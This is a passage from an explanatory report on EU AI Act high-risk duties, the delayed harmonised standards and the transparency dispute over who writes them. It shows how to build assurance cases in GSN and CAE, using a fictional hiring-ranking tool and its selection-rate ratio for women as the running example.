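Other rules can give the framework legal weight. A Texas law passed in 2025 protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A later administration can also rewrite the framework, including any guidance on bias that a provider relies on. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

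### What the AI Act requires

Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas in which an AI system can be high-risk. One is employment, which covers tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it includes the ranking tool. The table shows the main duties of the tool's provider.

| Article | Subject | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify risks to applicants, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
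| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the tool's design, testing and risk management before selling it |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Make the tool log events automatically |
| 13 | Information for users | Tell employers how to use the tool, how accurate it is and what risks are known |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the tool so that a person can understand and override its rankings |
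| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each throughout the tool's life |
| 17 | Quality management | Keep written policies and procedures for complying with the Act |

Under Article 40, products that follow harmonised standards are presumed to conform to the Act's requirements. The standards matter a great deal because those requirements are so general. The Act does not define how representative is "sufficiently" representative or what level of accuracy is "appropriate". This generality is deliberate and follows the usual approach of EU product laws since 1985, which is to set out "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards.

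The Act does require providers to document some of their reasoning. In the technical documentation, they must give the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. The provider of the ranking tool would therefore have to explain in writing why it relies on the selection-rate ratio, but it would not have to connect that explanation to the test results, the risk assessment and the instructions for employers in a single argument with a top-level claim. The Act never uses the term "assurance case". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models come closer to writing one if they sign the separate code of practice.

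Employers may also start using the ranking tool before any outsider has read its documentation. For most systems in Annex III, including hiring tools, the provider assesses its own conformity, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Authorities can demand the documentation later, so an audit is possible, but the requirements do not guarantee that anyone will carry one out.

### Why the deadlines moved

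These duties would have applied to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. By spring it was clear that the standards would not be ready, and the EU amended the Act. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the change on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

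Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new deadline for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts, have until August 2028. Mills notes that the amendment did not delay the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect on 2 August 2026. It also simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies.

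In the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blame the delayed standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies for a "compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The delay weakens the argument from legal certainty, because a list gives certainty only once it exists. Until then, companies have to interpret words like "appropriate" for themselves. The extra time helps them only if the committee finishes well before the new deadline.

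The Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might publish guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards did not satisfy the law.

### EN 18286 on quality management

EN 18286:2026, which supports Article 17, was the first of the new standards to reach the Official Journal. JTC 21 released a draft in October 2025, and the public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft failed to win the required approval, falling short on both the number of national bodies in favour and the vote weighted by population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments.

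The committee revised the text, and the second vote succeeded. That vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN 18286* (2026). The Commission then accepted the standard in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, reports that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the decision appeared in the Official Journal.

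EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. The October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), includes clauses on management responsibilities, staff competence, design, suppliers, changes to the system and the reporting of serious incidents. It defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, which also takes account of what customers expect. If the ranking tool broke the rules on bias, it would not meet the draft's definition of quality, however pleased the employers who bought it were.

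The draft suggests that a provider can verify that it has controlled risks to fundamental rights by consulting the people affected or organisations that represent them, asking independent experts to review its work, or testing the system in real conditions. However, these suggestions appear in a note to a definition, and a provider could meet the draft's requirements without adopting any particular one. The annex on consultation is "informative", which means that it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

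The legal effect of following EN 18286 is also less clear than its publicity suggests. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity under Article 40 as covering Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17, on quality management. But the Commission evidently thinks a standard can support a presumption for Article 17 too, because it considered ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose.

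### What prEN 18228 leaves open

The risk management standard will probably be the most relevant to the ranking tool's effect on women. It was still a draft (prEN 18228) in the autumn of 2026, and DIN's enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November, so the text may change.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 version of the draft, sets out a process for the whole life of an AI system. The provider first identifies hazards and works out how they could lead to harm. For the ranking tool, the hazard might be that past employers hired few women. A tool trained on their decisions could rank women low, and some would lose the chance of an interview. The provider estimates how likely and how severe this harm is, compares the risk with its criteria for acceptable risk, and takes measures to reduce it. It then evaluates the remaining risks, first individually and then for the system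 as a whole. Once the tool is on the market, the provider keeps collecting information and acts on it.

According to its scope, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider of the ranking tool could require a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80. This criterion is objective because two people with the same test data would reach the same result, but it includes no explanation of why 0.80 is high enough.

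US agencies adopted the 0.80 figure in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, as a rule of thumb for when a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny. European discrimination law contains no such ratio. The test is whether an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and, if so, whether the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Another provider could therefore read the same law and choose a minimum of 0.90. A tool with a ratio of 0.86 would then be acceptable to the first provider but not to the second.

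The provider also has to decide how to apply its number. The test covered 1,000 women and 1,000 men, so the measured ratio of 0.86 could differ from the true ratio by chance. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.73 to 1.01. The tool passes if the criterion refers to the measured ratio and fails if it refers to the lower end of the interval. If the tool ranked 100,000 women and shortlisted them at the same rate as in the test, it would shortlist 3,500 fewer than at the men's rate. More testing would not settle whether that is acceptable, so someone has to decide.

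The draft helps by requiring a policy for setting the criteria and a process for updating them. It also expects providers to take account of the "state of the art", meaning what people in the field generally accept as good practice. One informative annex discusses objective evidence for the criteria, and another discusses interference with fundamental rights. But the draft defines objective evidence as data that supports "the existence or verity of something". Data can show how often the tool passes over qualified women. To conclude that this is too often, the provider must also defend a premise about how much disadvantage is tolerable.

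There are good reasons not to fix a single level. The same standard has to cover hiring tools, exam-marking systems and AI in critical infrastructure, whose harms have little in common. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria, and the European draft borrows some of its terms. A committee of technical experts might be the wrong body to decide how much sex discrimination is tolerable.

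The open question may still be a problem when the Commission reviews the finished text, because its checklist calls for standards that leave no room for arbitrary choices. JTC 21 could reply that a choice is not arbitrary if the provider makes it through a documented process. That reply would be more convincing if the process also required the provider to give its reasons in a form others could challenge.

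The draft comes close to this with its "risk management file", which it defines as the records and other documents that risk management produces. The file would contain the criteria, the test plan and the results. The definition does not require these documents to form an argument, so a provider could repeat the mistake of the car manufacturers who collected their work products and treated them as a safety case. Neither this draft's table of contents nor that of the draft of EN 18286 lists an assurance case, and ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework do not require one. All of these documents allow a provider to write one, and the decision that a remaining risk is acceptable is an obvious place to start.

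### The dispute over who takes part

Harmonised standards have legal effects, so critics want to know who writes them. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Software testing experts who can agree on how to measure an error rate have no special authority to decide how a company should weigh an applicant's right to equal treatment.

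Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and only 9% came from civil society (Euronews, 2025). Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for US companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count, based on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group launched in March 2025. In it, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may differ because one relied on a questionnaire and because they used different categories. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the difference because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members' affiliations. The Commission said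 it had no official statistics of its own.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It relied partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry in September and asked to inspect the Commission's documents.

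The European Commission (2025) defended the process when the campaign group questioned it, explaining that minutes and lists of participants exist but only the participating experts can see them. In its reply to the Ombudsman the following year, the Commission argued that a draft is not part of EU law because it has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes its reference. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

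The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that sell AI systems, whose technical knowledge the Commission considers essential. This is a reasonable objection to banning conflicts of interest but a weaker one to requiring disclosure, because a company's expert can contribute just as much when the public knows who employs them.

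Civil society has some influence. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work. The consumer association ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, for work on all subjects, not only AI. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. ANEC helped to write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process. Job applicants are unlikely to follow years of committee meetings themselves, so they depend on these groups to represent them.

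In April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho asked for a meeting with the Commission. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified its role but found that important questions about transparency remained. In its 2024 judgment, the court had dealt with finished standards and taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

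Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of their work was meaningful. But Anjinho also made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more open. The office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission, which had argued in February that the standards bodies' rules of procedure were an internal matter for those bodies.

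## Matching the claims of a case to the clauses of a standard

An assurance case and a list of requirements can draw on the same evidence. To turn the records that the AI Act requires into an assurance case, the provider of the ranking tool has to match each clause with a claim about the tool and then identify what the records don't prove.

### From clauses to claims

The provider first lists the clauses that apply. On its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission gives the example of an employment agency's system that ranks candidates for vacancies. It concludes that the system is high-risk and qualifies for no exception, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The ranking tool does much the same job, so the list includes Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the Act, along with the clauses of any standard the provider follows.

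The list should record the version of each text. The 2026 amendment deleted the fifth paragraph of Article 10, so a list from 2025 might cite a paragraph that no longer exists. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, refers to a new Article 4a.

An assurance case needs separate arguments for the claims that a tool conforms to Article 10 and that it treats applicants fairly, though the two arguments can share evidence. The first claim compares the tool with a legal text and the second is about what happens to people, so either can be true without the other. A tool that shortlists women and men at the same rate still breaks Article 12 if it does not log events automatically. A provider can also examine its data for bias, correct what it finds and still sell a tool that passes over qualified women for a reason nobody thought to test.

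To conclude that its tool is fair because it conforms, the provider would need the extra premise that every conforming tool is fair. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has a template for this type of inference, which it calls a "guideline-based argument". In its example, the premises are that a system follows the company's safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The second premise is hard to defend when the framework is a law that leaves providers to decide which risks are acceptable.

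**Claims should be possible to disprove.** Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative". The provider could turn this into the claim that, in each job category, women's share of the test applicants is within five percentage points of their share of last year's real applicants. An auditor could check this claim against the figures and find it false.

Some clauses are easier to turn into claims than others. A guide to Article 15 by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, divides the checks on accuracy and robustness into yes-or-no items and items that depend on context. A provider either has or has not documented its error rates, for example, but deciding whether its accuracy thresholds suit the intended use takes judgement. Most of the yes-or-no items concern documents, so a provider that wrote claims only for those items would produce a case mainly about its documentation.

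A claim that a check took place needs different evidence from a claim about what the check found. The minutes of a bias review support the claim that the provider held one, but a claim about women's chances of reaching the shortlist needs the figures from the review.

**A case needs to justify any threshold the standard leaves open.** The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but doesn't set any. Because the thresholds must be defined before testing, a provider that chose a threshold of 0.80 after seeing a result of 0.86 would not meet the requirement. A dated test plan shows when the provider chose the number, but not why it is right.

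The provider could compare the tool with the process it replaces. If recruiters working by hand shortlist women at 0.82 times the men's rate, a ratio of 0.86 is an improvement, though the result may still be discriminatory. Alternatively, the provider could apply the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links to acceptable risk under the Act. If making the tool ignore career breaks would raise the ratio to 0.95 with only a small loss of accuracy, the provider would probably have to do it under this principle, because the loss is small compared with the benefit. A fixed minimum of 0.80 would not require the change, since the tool already meets it.

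This principle comes from physical safety, and it is less clear that a company may weigh unequal treatment against its own costs. VDE, a German engineering association, points out that the draft standard prEN 18228 extends the medical-device approach to fundamental rights. The draft leaves this choice to the provider.

**It helps to look for risks that no clause covers.** Article 9 counts only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users technical information. Suppose most employers in a town buy the same tool for ranking applicants. An applicant it wrongly ranks low loses a chance at all of them, whereas separate recruiters would have made different mistakes. The provider might argue that it doesn't have to count this risk because it cannot design it away. Even if that is correct, an applicant could dispute the claim that the tool treats people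 fairly.

The provider will probably miss such risks if it starts its search from the clauses. It can instead follow an application from the job advertisement to the interview and list what could go wrong for the applicant. For each problem, it asks which claim in the case would be false if the problem occurred. If no claim would be false, the case is missing one.

### The ranking tool, clause by clause

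The table applies these steps to six clauses. Apart from the original selection test, the evidence is as fictional as the tool.

| Clause | Claim | Evidence | What remains to be argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9: thresholds set before testing | The provider chose a minimum ratio of 0.80 before running the selection test | Dated test plan | Why the selection-rate ratio is the right measure |
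| prEN 18228: criteria for acceptable risk | The ratio in the test was at least 0.80 | Test record, which gives 0.86 | Why 0.80 is high enough, and why the provider should not aim higher |
| AI Act, Article 10: representative data | Test applicants match last year's real applicants in occupation, age and career breaks, within five percentage points | Comparison with the records of three employers | Why these characteristics matter most, and whether other employers' applicants are similar |
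| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Recruiters correct at least 90% of rankings in which the provider has planted an error | Trial with 40 recruiters | Why 90% is enough, and whether busy recruiters do as well |
| AI Act, Article 15: accuracy | At least 80% of the women and 80% of the men on the shortlist are qualified | Independent recruiters' review of all 465 shortlisted applicants | How many qualified applicants the tool left out |
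| AI Act, Article 17: quality management | The provider repeats the selection test before every release | Release records for the past year | Whether the tool passed, and what the provider did if it failed |

For the claim about human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who can override a system also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A screenshot of an override button would show that recruiters can change a ranking, but not that they notice when they should. If recruiters missed most of the planted errors, the provider could not count their oversight as a safeguard when arguing that the remaining risk to women was acceptable.

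Annex IV, on technical documentation, covers accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Having recruiters review more of the shortlist would not complete the evidence on accuracy, because they would find only unqualified people whom the tool let through. Wrongly rejected women matter most to the claim about fairness, and to find them the provider would also have to review a sample of the 1,535 applicants who did not make the shortlist.

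That review could settle the accuracy question in the last column, but more data would not justify the minimum of 0.80. Marking which gaps need more evidence and which need a reason helps keep the provider from ordering another test when someone has to make and defend a decision.

### How the matching goes wrong

Copying the clauses into the table's claims column is quick, but it can produce claims that are too weak or too vague. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, but the claim "the provider has examined the data for possible biases" would be true even if the provider had found a serious bias and ignored it. The claim "the data are sufficiently representative" can't be refuted until someone defines "sufficiently". A reviewer can detect both faults by imagining a much worse tool and checking whether any of the claims would become false.

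A provider can also use one test as evidence for many clauses, which is sometimes reasonable. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital model of UK airspace, notes that one piece of evidence may justify several claims. The selection test, for example, is relevant to risk, data and accuracy. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the items depend on one another or could all fail from a common cause.

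If the provider generated the 2,000 test applications with a language model and few of them included a career break, the ratio of 0.86 would be a poor guide to real applicants, and every claim that relied on it would lose support. A reader who saw the test listed under three articles might have counted it as three separate reasons to trust the tool. The provider can find claims that depend on the same evidence by removing one item at a time and noting which claims lose support. If half the case depends on the selection test, the case needs another source of evidence, such as shortlists from employers who already use the tool.

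An ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate belongs in the row on quality management because it covers only the provider's procedures. A writer might place it beside the selection-rate ratio instead because it comes from an independent auditor, while the test record comes from the provider.

### AMLAS, the forerunner

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It explains how to build a safety case for a single machine-learning component. The process has six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a pattern for part of the argument, which developers complete with the records they produce at that stage. The people who train the model do not see the data used for final verification,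 so a flaw in the development data is less likely to affect all the evidence.

AMLAS starts from the ways the whole system could cause harm rather than from a list of clauses. This makes it better suited to finding risks that no clause covers, but it does not link each claim to the legal duty it would satisfy.

In 2023, Markus Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, but only for a narrow set of driving conditions. Their trial showed that a team can follow the AMLAS guidance to the end, but not whether the resulting argument would hold on a real road.

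### A framework that starts from the law

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) start from the legal text and sort the Act's duties into 11 requirements. Seven follow the principles in an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, and they added four on quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then divide the 11 into 48 narrower requirements and link these to 66 verification activities from standards, an auditors' manual and research papers.

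Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls, which check a procedure or safeguard, and only 13 are tests, which examine how the system behaves. Some of the tests don't require a particular result. For fairness in algorithms, for example, the assessor verifies that the provider has applied fairness metrics across protected groups, so a ranking tool with a ratio of 0.40 could pass as long as the provider had calculated the ratio.

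The activity for accuracy has a similar gap. The assessor reviews whether the model's confidence scores match its performance, so a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would do well. Buscemi and colleagues encourage others to extend the framework with measures for particular fields. A provider could add its thresholds this way, but it would have to justify them.

The researchers tried the framework on an AI system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network, from the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania. Some entries in their results describe work the team had done, such as testing the detector with synthetic attacks. Others are instructions, such as to provide a datasheet or to ensure that the system has a fallback mode. The researchers report no pass or fail results, so the trial shows how to organise an assessment but not whether the detector met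 the requirements.

The entry on fairness records that the team balanced its attack data. This is sensible for a detector, but it concerns kinds of attack, not groups of people. The framework also calls for involving affected users and communities, but the matching entry mentions security experts and engineers. In both cases, the team reported the closest activity it had. The fairness entry would have been more informative if it had explained why discrimination was or was not a concern for this system.

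### Self-certification with the Fraunhofer catalogue

The German research organisation Fraunhofer publishes an AI Assessment Catalogue, which works like a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor gathers evidence for each criterion and uses it to argue that the system meets the requirement, so the catalogue is closer to an assurance case than a simple checklist is.

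Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used it to assess their own system, which classifies facial expressions as anger, fear, calm or surprise. They rebuilt a model from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They assessed the rebuilt model for reliability and fairness, improved it and assessed it again. They left out the other four dimensions, partly for lack of time.

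The process revealed that the rebuilt model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely higher than its confidence in the alternatives. The accuracy figures could not have shown this fault. The model was right 53.88% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team also could not answer the catalogue's questions about fairness at first, because the images had no labels for race, gender or age. It added images, used software to label the faces and trained a larger model.

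The new model was right 68.19% of the time, above the team's minimum of 60%. The comparison with the old model is imperfect because the two figures come from different sets of images. Confidence rose to 78.7%, which the team counts as an improvement. If that is the average over all the test images, however, the model has become overconfident, because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy. Using the calibration check in Buscemi and colleagues' framework would have led the team to consider this.

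The assessment is weakest where the team had to justify a threshold. Accuracy was nearly 70% for faces labelled Caucasian and 62% for those labelled African-American. Autischer and colleagues call the largest racial gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable without giving a reason. Accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 and over, but here the team gives reasons that a reader can at least dispute. It says that it could not find more training data and that older people were not the installation's main audience. It accepts that other uses would require a solution.

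The team concludes that its system satisfies the catalogue on both dimensions, but does not conclude that it conforms to the AI Act. The trial supports using the catalogue during development, when its questions can still lead to a better model. It gives less reason to trust the final verdict, because the people who reached it had also built the system and chosen what counted as acceptable.

### What CEDAR-42001 adds to a management audit

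*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents a method meant to get more information from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of AI systems that control physical equipment, such as robots. The method divides the standard's main clauses into 159 questions and keeps the finding for each. It then adds which part of the system the practice concerns, how mature the practice is, how mature it should be given the risk, and what the organisation should do next. An assessor scores maturity from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including whether the organisation monitors the practice and improves it.

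The researchers invented a robot company, Meridian Robotics, and wrote a set of records for it. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, but only 49 of those answers reached the "high assurance" category. Because the researchers had defined this category themselves, they also tried four other definitions, and the share of conforming answers that qualified ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. One weakness in Meridian's records illustrates how a company could pass most of an audit without monitoring its AI model's performance in use. Since Meridian is fictional, the figures do not show how often certified firms conform without high assurance.

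They also applied the method to a crash in San Francisco in October 2023, in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. They could answer 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. This is unsurprising, because accident reports concentrate on what went wrong.

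The method was more useful for sorting the failures. One serious nonconformity concerned what the company had disclosed, and another concerned how the software controlled the car after the collision. An auditor would give both the same grade, but different people would have to fix them.

Surve and colleagues acknowledge that even a "high assurance" score applies to a practice and not to the deployed system. Using a similar method, the ranking tool's provider could learn that its procedure for repeating the selection test was immature, but not what the ratio was.

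### Reusable templates for safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers ready-made claims and arguments instead of a breakdown of the law. Its review of 112 studies found that many did not define what counted as acceptable, and at most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after release. The 2026 templates therefore require writers to state any comparator or threshold they use, the quality criteria for their evidence, and the changes that would require a new check.

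The templates distinguish between claims that a system is acceptably safe, that it is no worse than an existing system, that it is safe within stated limits, and that it is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability. Each kind of claim needs a different argument. For example, if the ranking tool's provider claimed that the tool was no worse than human recruiters, the provider would also have to measure the recruiters' performance and explain why it was an acceptable standard.

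The researchers tried this kind of claim on a government system for evaluating tenders. Two people normally score each bid, but in the pilot OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. There were no correct scores to test against, so the safety case claimed that the new process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% with one person and the AI and 3.0% with two people, both below the chosen limit of 5%.

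These results support only part of the claim. Consistency is weak evidence of fairness, since a person and an AI that both undervalue small suppliers would agree with each other. The team reports measuring fairness as well, but the case gives no figures for it. The difference in consistency is also tiny, less than half a tender out of 200 if the rates count whole tenders. The 5% limit is looser than the human rate, so a system with a rate of 4.9% would meet it while being less consistent than the process it replaced.

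The case uses human reviewers as the comparator without arguing for that choice, on the grounds that government procedures already accept them. That may be enough for procurement officials, but a supplier who believes human reviewers have always been unfair would want a better reason. The template has a place to justify the comparator, but the team chose to leave the justification out.

None of these four recent trials tested whether another team would have reached the same result. CEDAR-42001 always produces the same output from the same scores, but assessors choose the scores, and its developers acknowledge that they have not measured how well assessors agree. Two teams could apply the matching procedure to the same records for the ranking tool and compare their claims, their thresholds and the risks they added. Until someone runs such a trial, an employer comparing cases from two providers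 cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the tools and how much is due to the people who wrote the cases.

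## The case for a shared diagram notation and data model

Two providers with similar evidence can write cases that an employer cannot compare, because each arranges its reasoning differently. To avoid this, supporters of a shared notation want every writer to build arguments from the same few kinds of element, joined by the same kinds of link. Readers would then need to learn only one format, and software could store an argument, check its structure and transfer it to another company.

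Supporters of a shared notation object to ordinary prose because it can hide the structure of an argument. The provider of the ranking tool might write: "Our selection test, on 2,000 applicants typical of those our customers receive, confirms that the tool is fair." The sentence contains a claim, an item of evidence and an unsupported statement that the applicants were typical. A hurried reader may accept that statement without noticing it. If the provider has to put it in its own box in a diagram, the lack of evidence beneath it is easier to see.

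A volunteer working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for people who work on system safety, maintains GSN, the best-known notation. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) says that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover an argument, and then comment on its presentation instead of its content. The club expects GSN to help developers, assessors and certifiers understand the case better and agree sooner on how to argue it, but does not promise that a diagram makes an argument true.

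### The elements of GSN

Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Version 3, from May 2021, has six core elements.

| Element | Shape | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
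| Context | Rounded rectangle | A reference to background information, or a statement such as a definition |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for a claim's inclusion or wording, or for the choice of strategy |

The notation has two types of link. A SupportedBy link, drawn with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An InContextOf link, drawn with a hollow arrowhead, attaches a context, assumption or justification to a goal or strategy. Links cannot form loops, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly.

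A strategy cannot link to a solution, so evidence always sits beneath a claim, and SCSC recommends that this claim state exactly what the evidence shows. A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks a line of argument that the writer has not yet developed. Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element.

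### The ranking tool's case in GSN

In indented text, the provider's fairness argument could look like this:

- Goal G1: The tool does not disadvantage women who apply for office jobs.
  - Context C1: "Disadvantage" means a selection-rate ratio below 0.80.
  - Justification J1: US agencies use 0.80 as a rule of thumb for hiring.
  - Strategy S1: Argument from the selection test to applicants in use.
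    - Assumption A1: Employers interview the applicants whom the tool shortlists.
    - Goal G2: The selection-rate ratio in the test was at least 0.80.
      - Solution Sn1: Selection test record, results section.
    - Goal G3: The test applicants resemble the applicants whom the tool will rank.
      - Goal G4: The test applicants match last year's applicants at three employers in occupation, age and career breaks, within five percentage points.
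        - Solution Sn2: Comparison with the three employers' records.
      - Goal G5: Applicants at other employers are similar to those at the three. (Undeveloped)

In a diagram, InContextOf links would attach C1, J1 and A1, and SupportedBy links would join the rest. An employer can see at once that the provider has no evidence for G5. J1 is also valid in the notation, although a US rule of thumb is a weak reason for a European employer.

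If the provider cannot find evidence for G5, SCSC advises it to weaken the claim and then revise every claim that depends on it. The provider could limit G1 to the three employers whose records it has. It would then not need G5, and G1 would be better supported, but the provider would have a smaller market.

The provider could also have started from the bottom, by asking what each existing record proves and then looking for higher claims that the records support together. This suits a company that has collected documents without an argument, as some car manufacturers did with their work products. SCSC recommends it only for experienced writers, because it takes skill to see which combinations of evidence will support the claim they need.

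A GSN diagram presents the goals beneath a claim as jointly enough to establish it, but doesn't show how much each one contributes. Suppose the provider had two independent selection tests. Losing one might only weaken the case, whereas losing G3 would leave nothing to connect the test to real applicants. The arrows look the same in both situations. SCSC leaves experts to judge how far a fault in one element damages the claims above it, and suggests recording the reasons in an accompanying text.

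Version 3 introduced symbols for objections. A dashed arrow connects counter-evidence to the element or link it challenges, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) connects this addition with Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. If a fourth employer found a ratio of 0.70 among its own applicants, a reviewer could attach that result to G1 as counter-evidence. The provider would have to answer the objection, narrow G1 or leave the objection in the diagram as an accepted doubt.

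### How CAE differs

CAE comes from Adelard, a London consultancy that specialises in critical systems and maintains the guidance on it. It has three main kinds of box, for claims, arguments and evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, a closely related technique, as a simplified version of GSN. The upper part of the provider's case might look like this in CAE:

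- Claim: The selection-rate ratio for women who apply for office jobs is at least 0.80 in use.
  - Argument: The ratio in use will be close to the ratio in the test, because the tool is the same and the applicants are similar.
    - Claim: The ratio in the test was at least 0.80.
      - Evidence: Selection test record.
    - Claim: The test applicants resemble the applicants whom the tool will rank.
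    - Claim: Employers interview the applicants whom the tool shortlists.

CAE has no context element, so the provider has written the definition of "disadvantage" into the top claim. The assumption about employers is now a claim, so a reader can ask for evidence for it.

The CAE argument box also does more than a GSN strategy, because the writer uses it to explain why the lower claims are enough. SCSC wants writers to be able to delete every GSN strategy without affecting the logic, and compares a strategy to a note between two lines of algebra, such as "divide both sides by y". A provider that uses GSN can use a justification to give the same explanation, but the notation does not require one.

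### What SACM adds

An ordinary drawing program stores a diagram only as a set of shapes. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) defines, in a form software can use, what an assurance case can contain and how the parts relate. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that also maintains the UML language for software design, publishes SACM. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the current formal version is 2.3, from October 2023, and a beta of version 2.4 appeared in September 2026.

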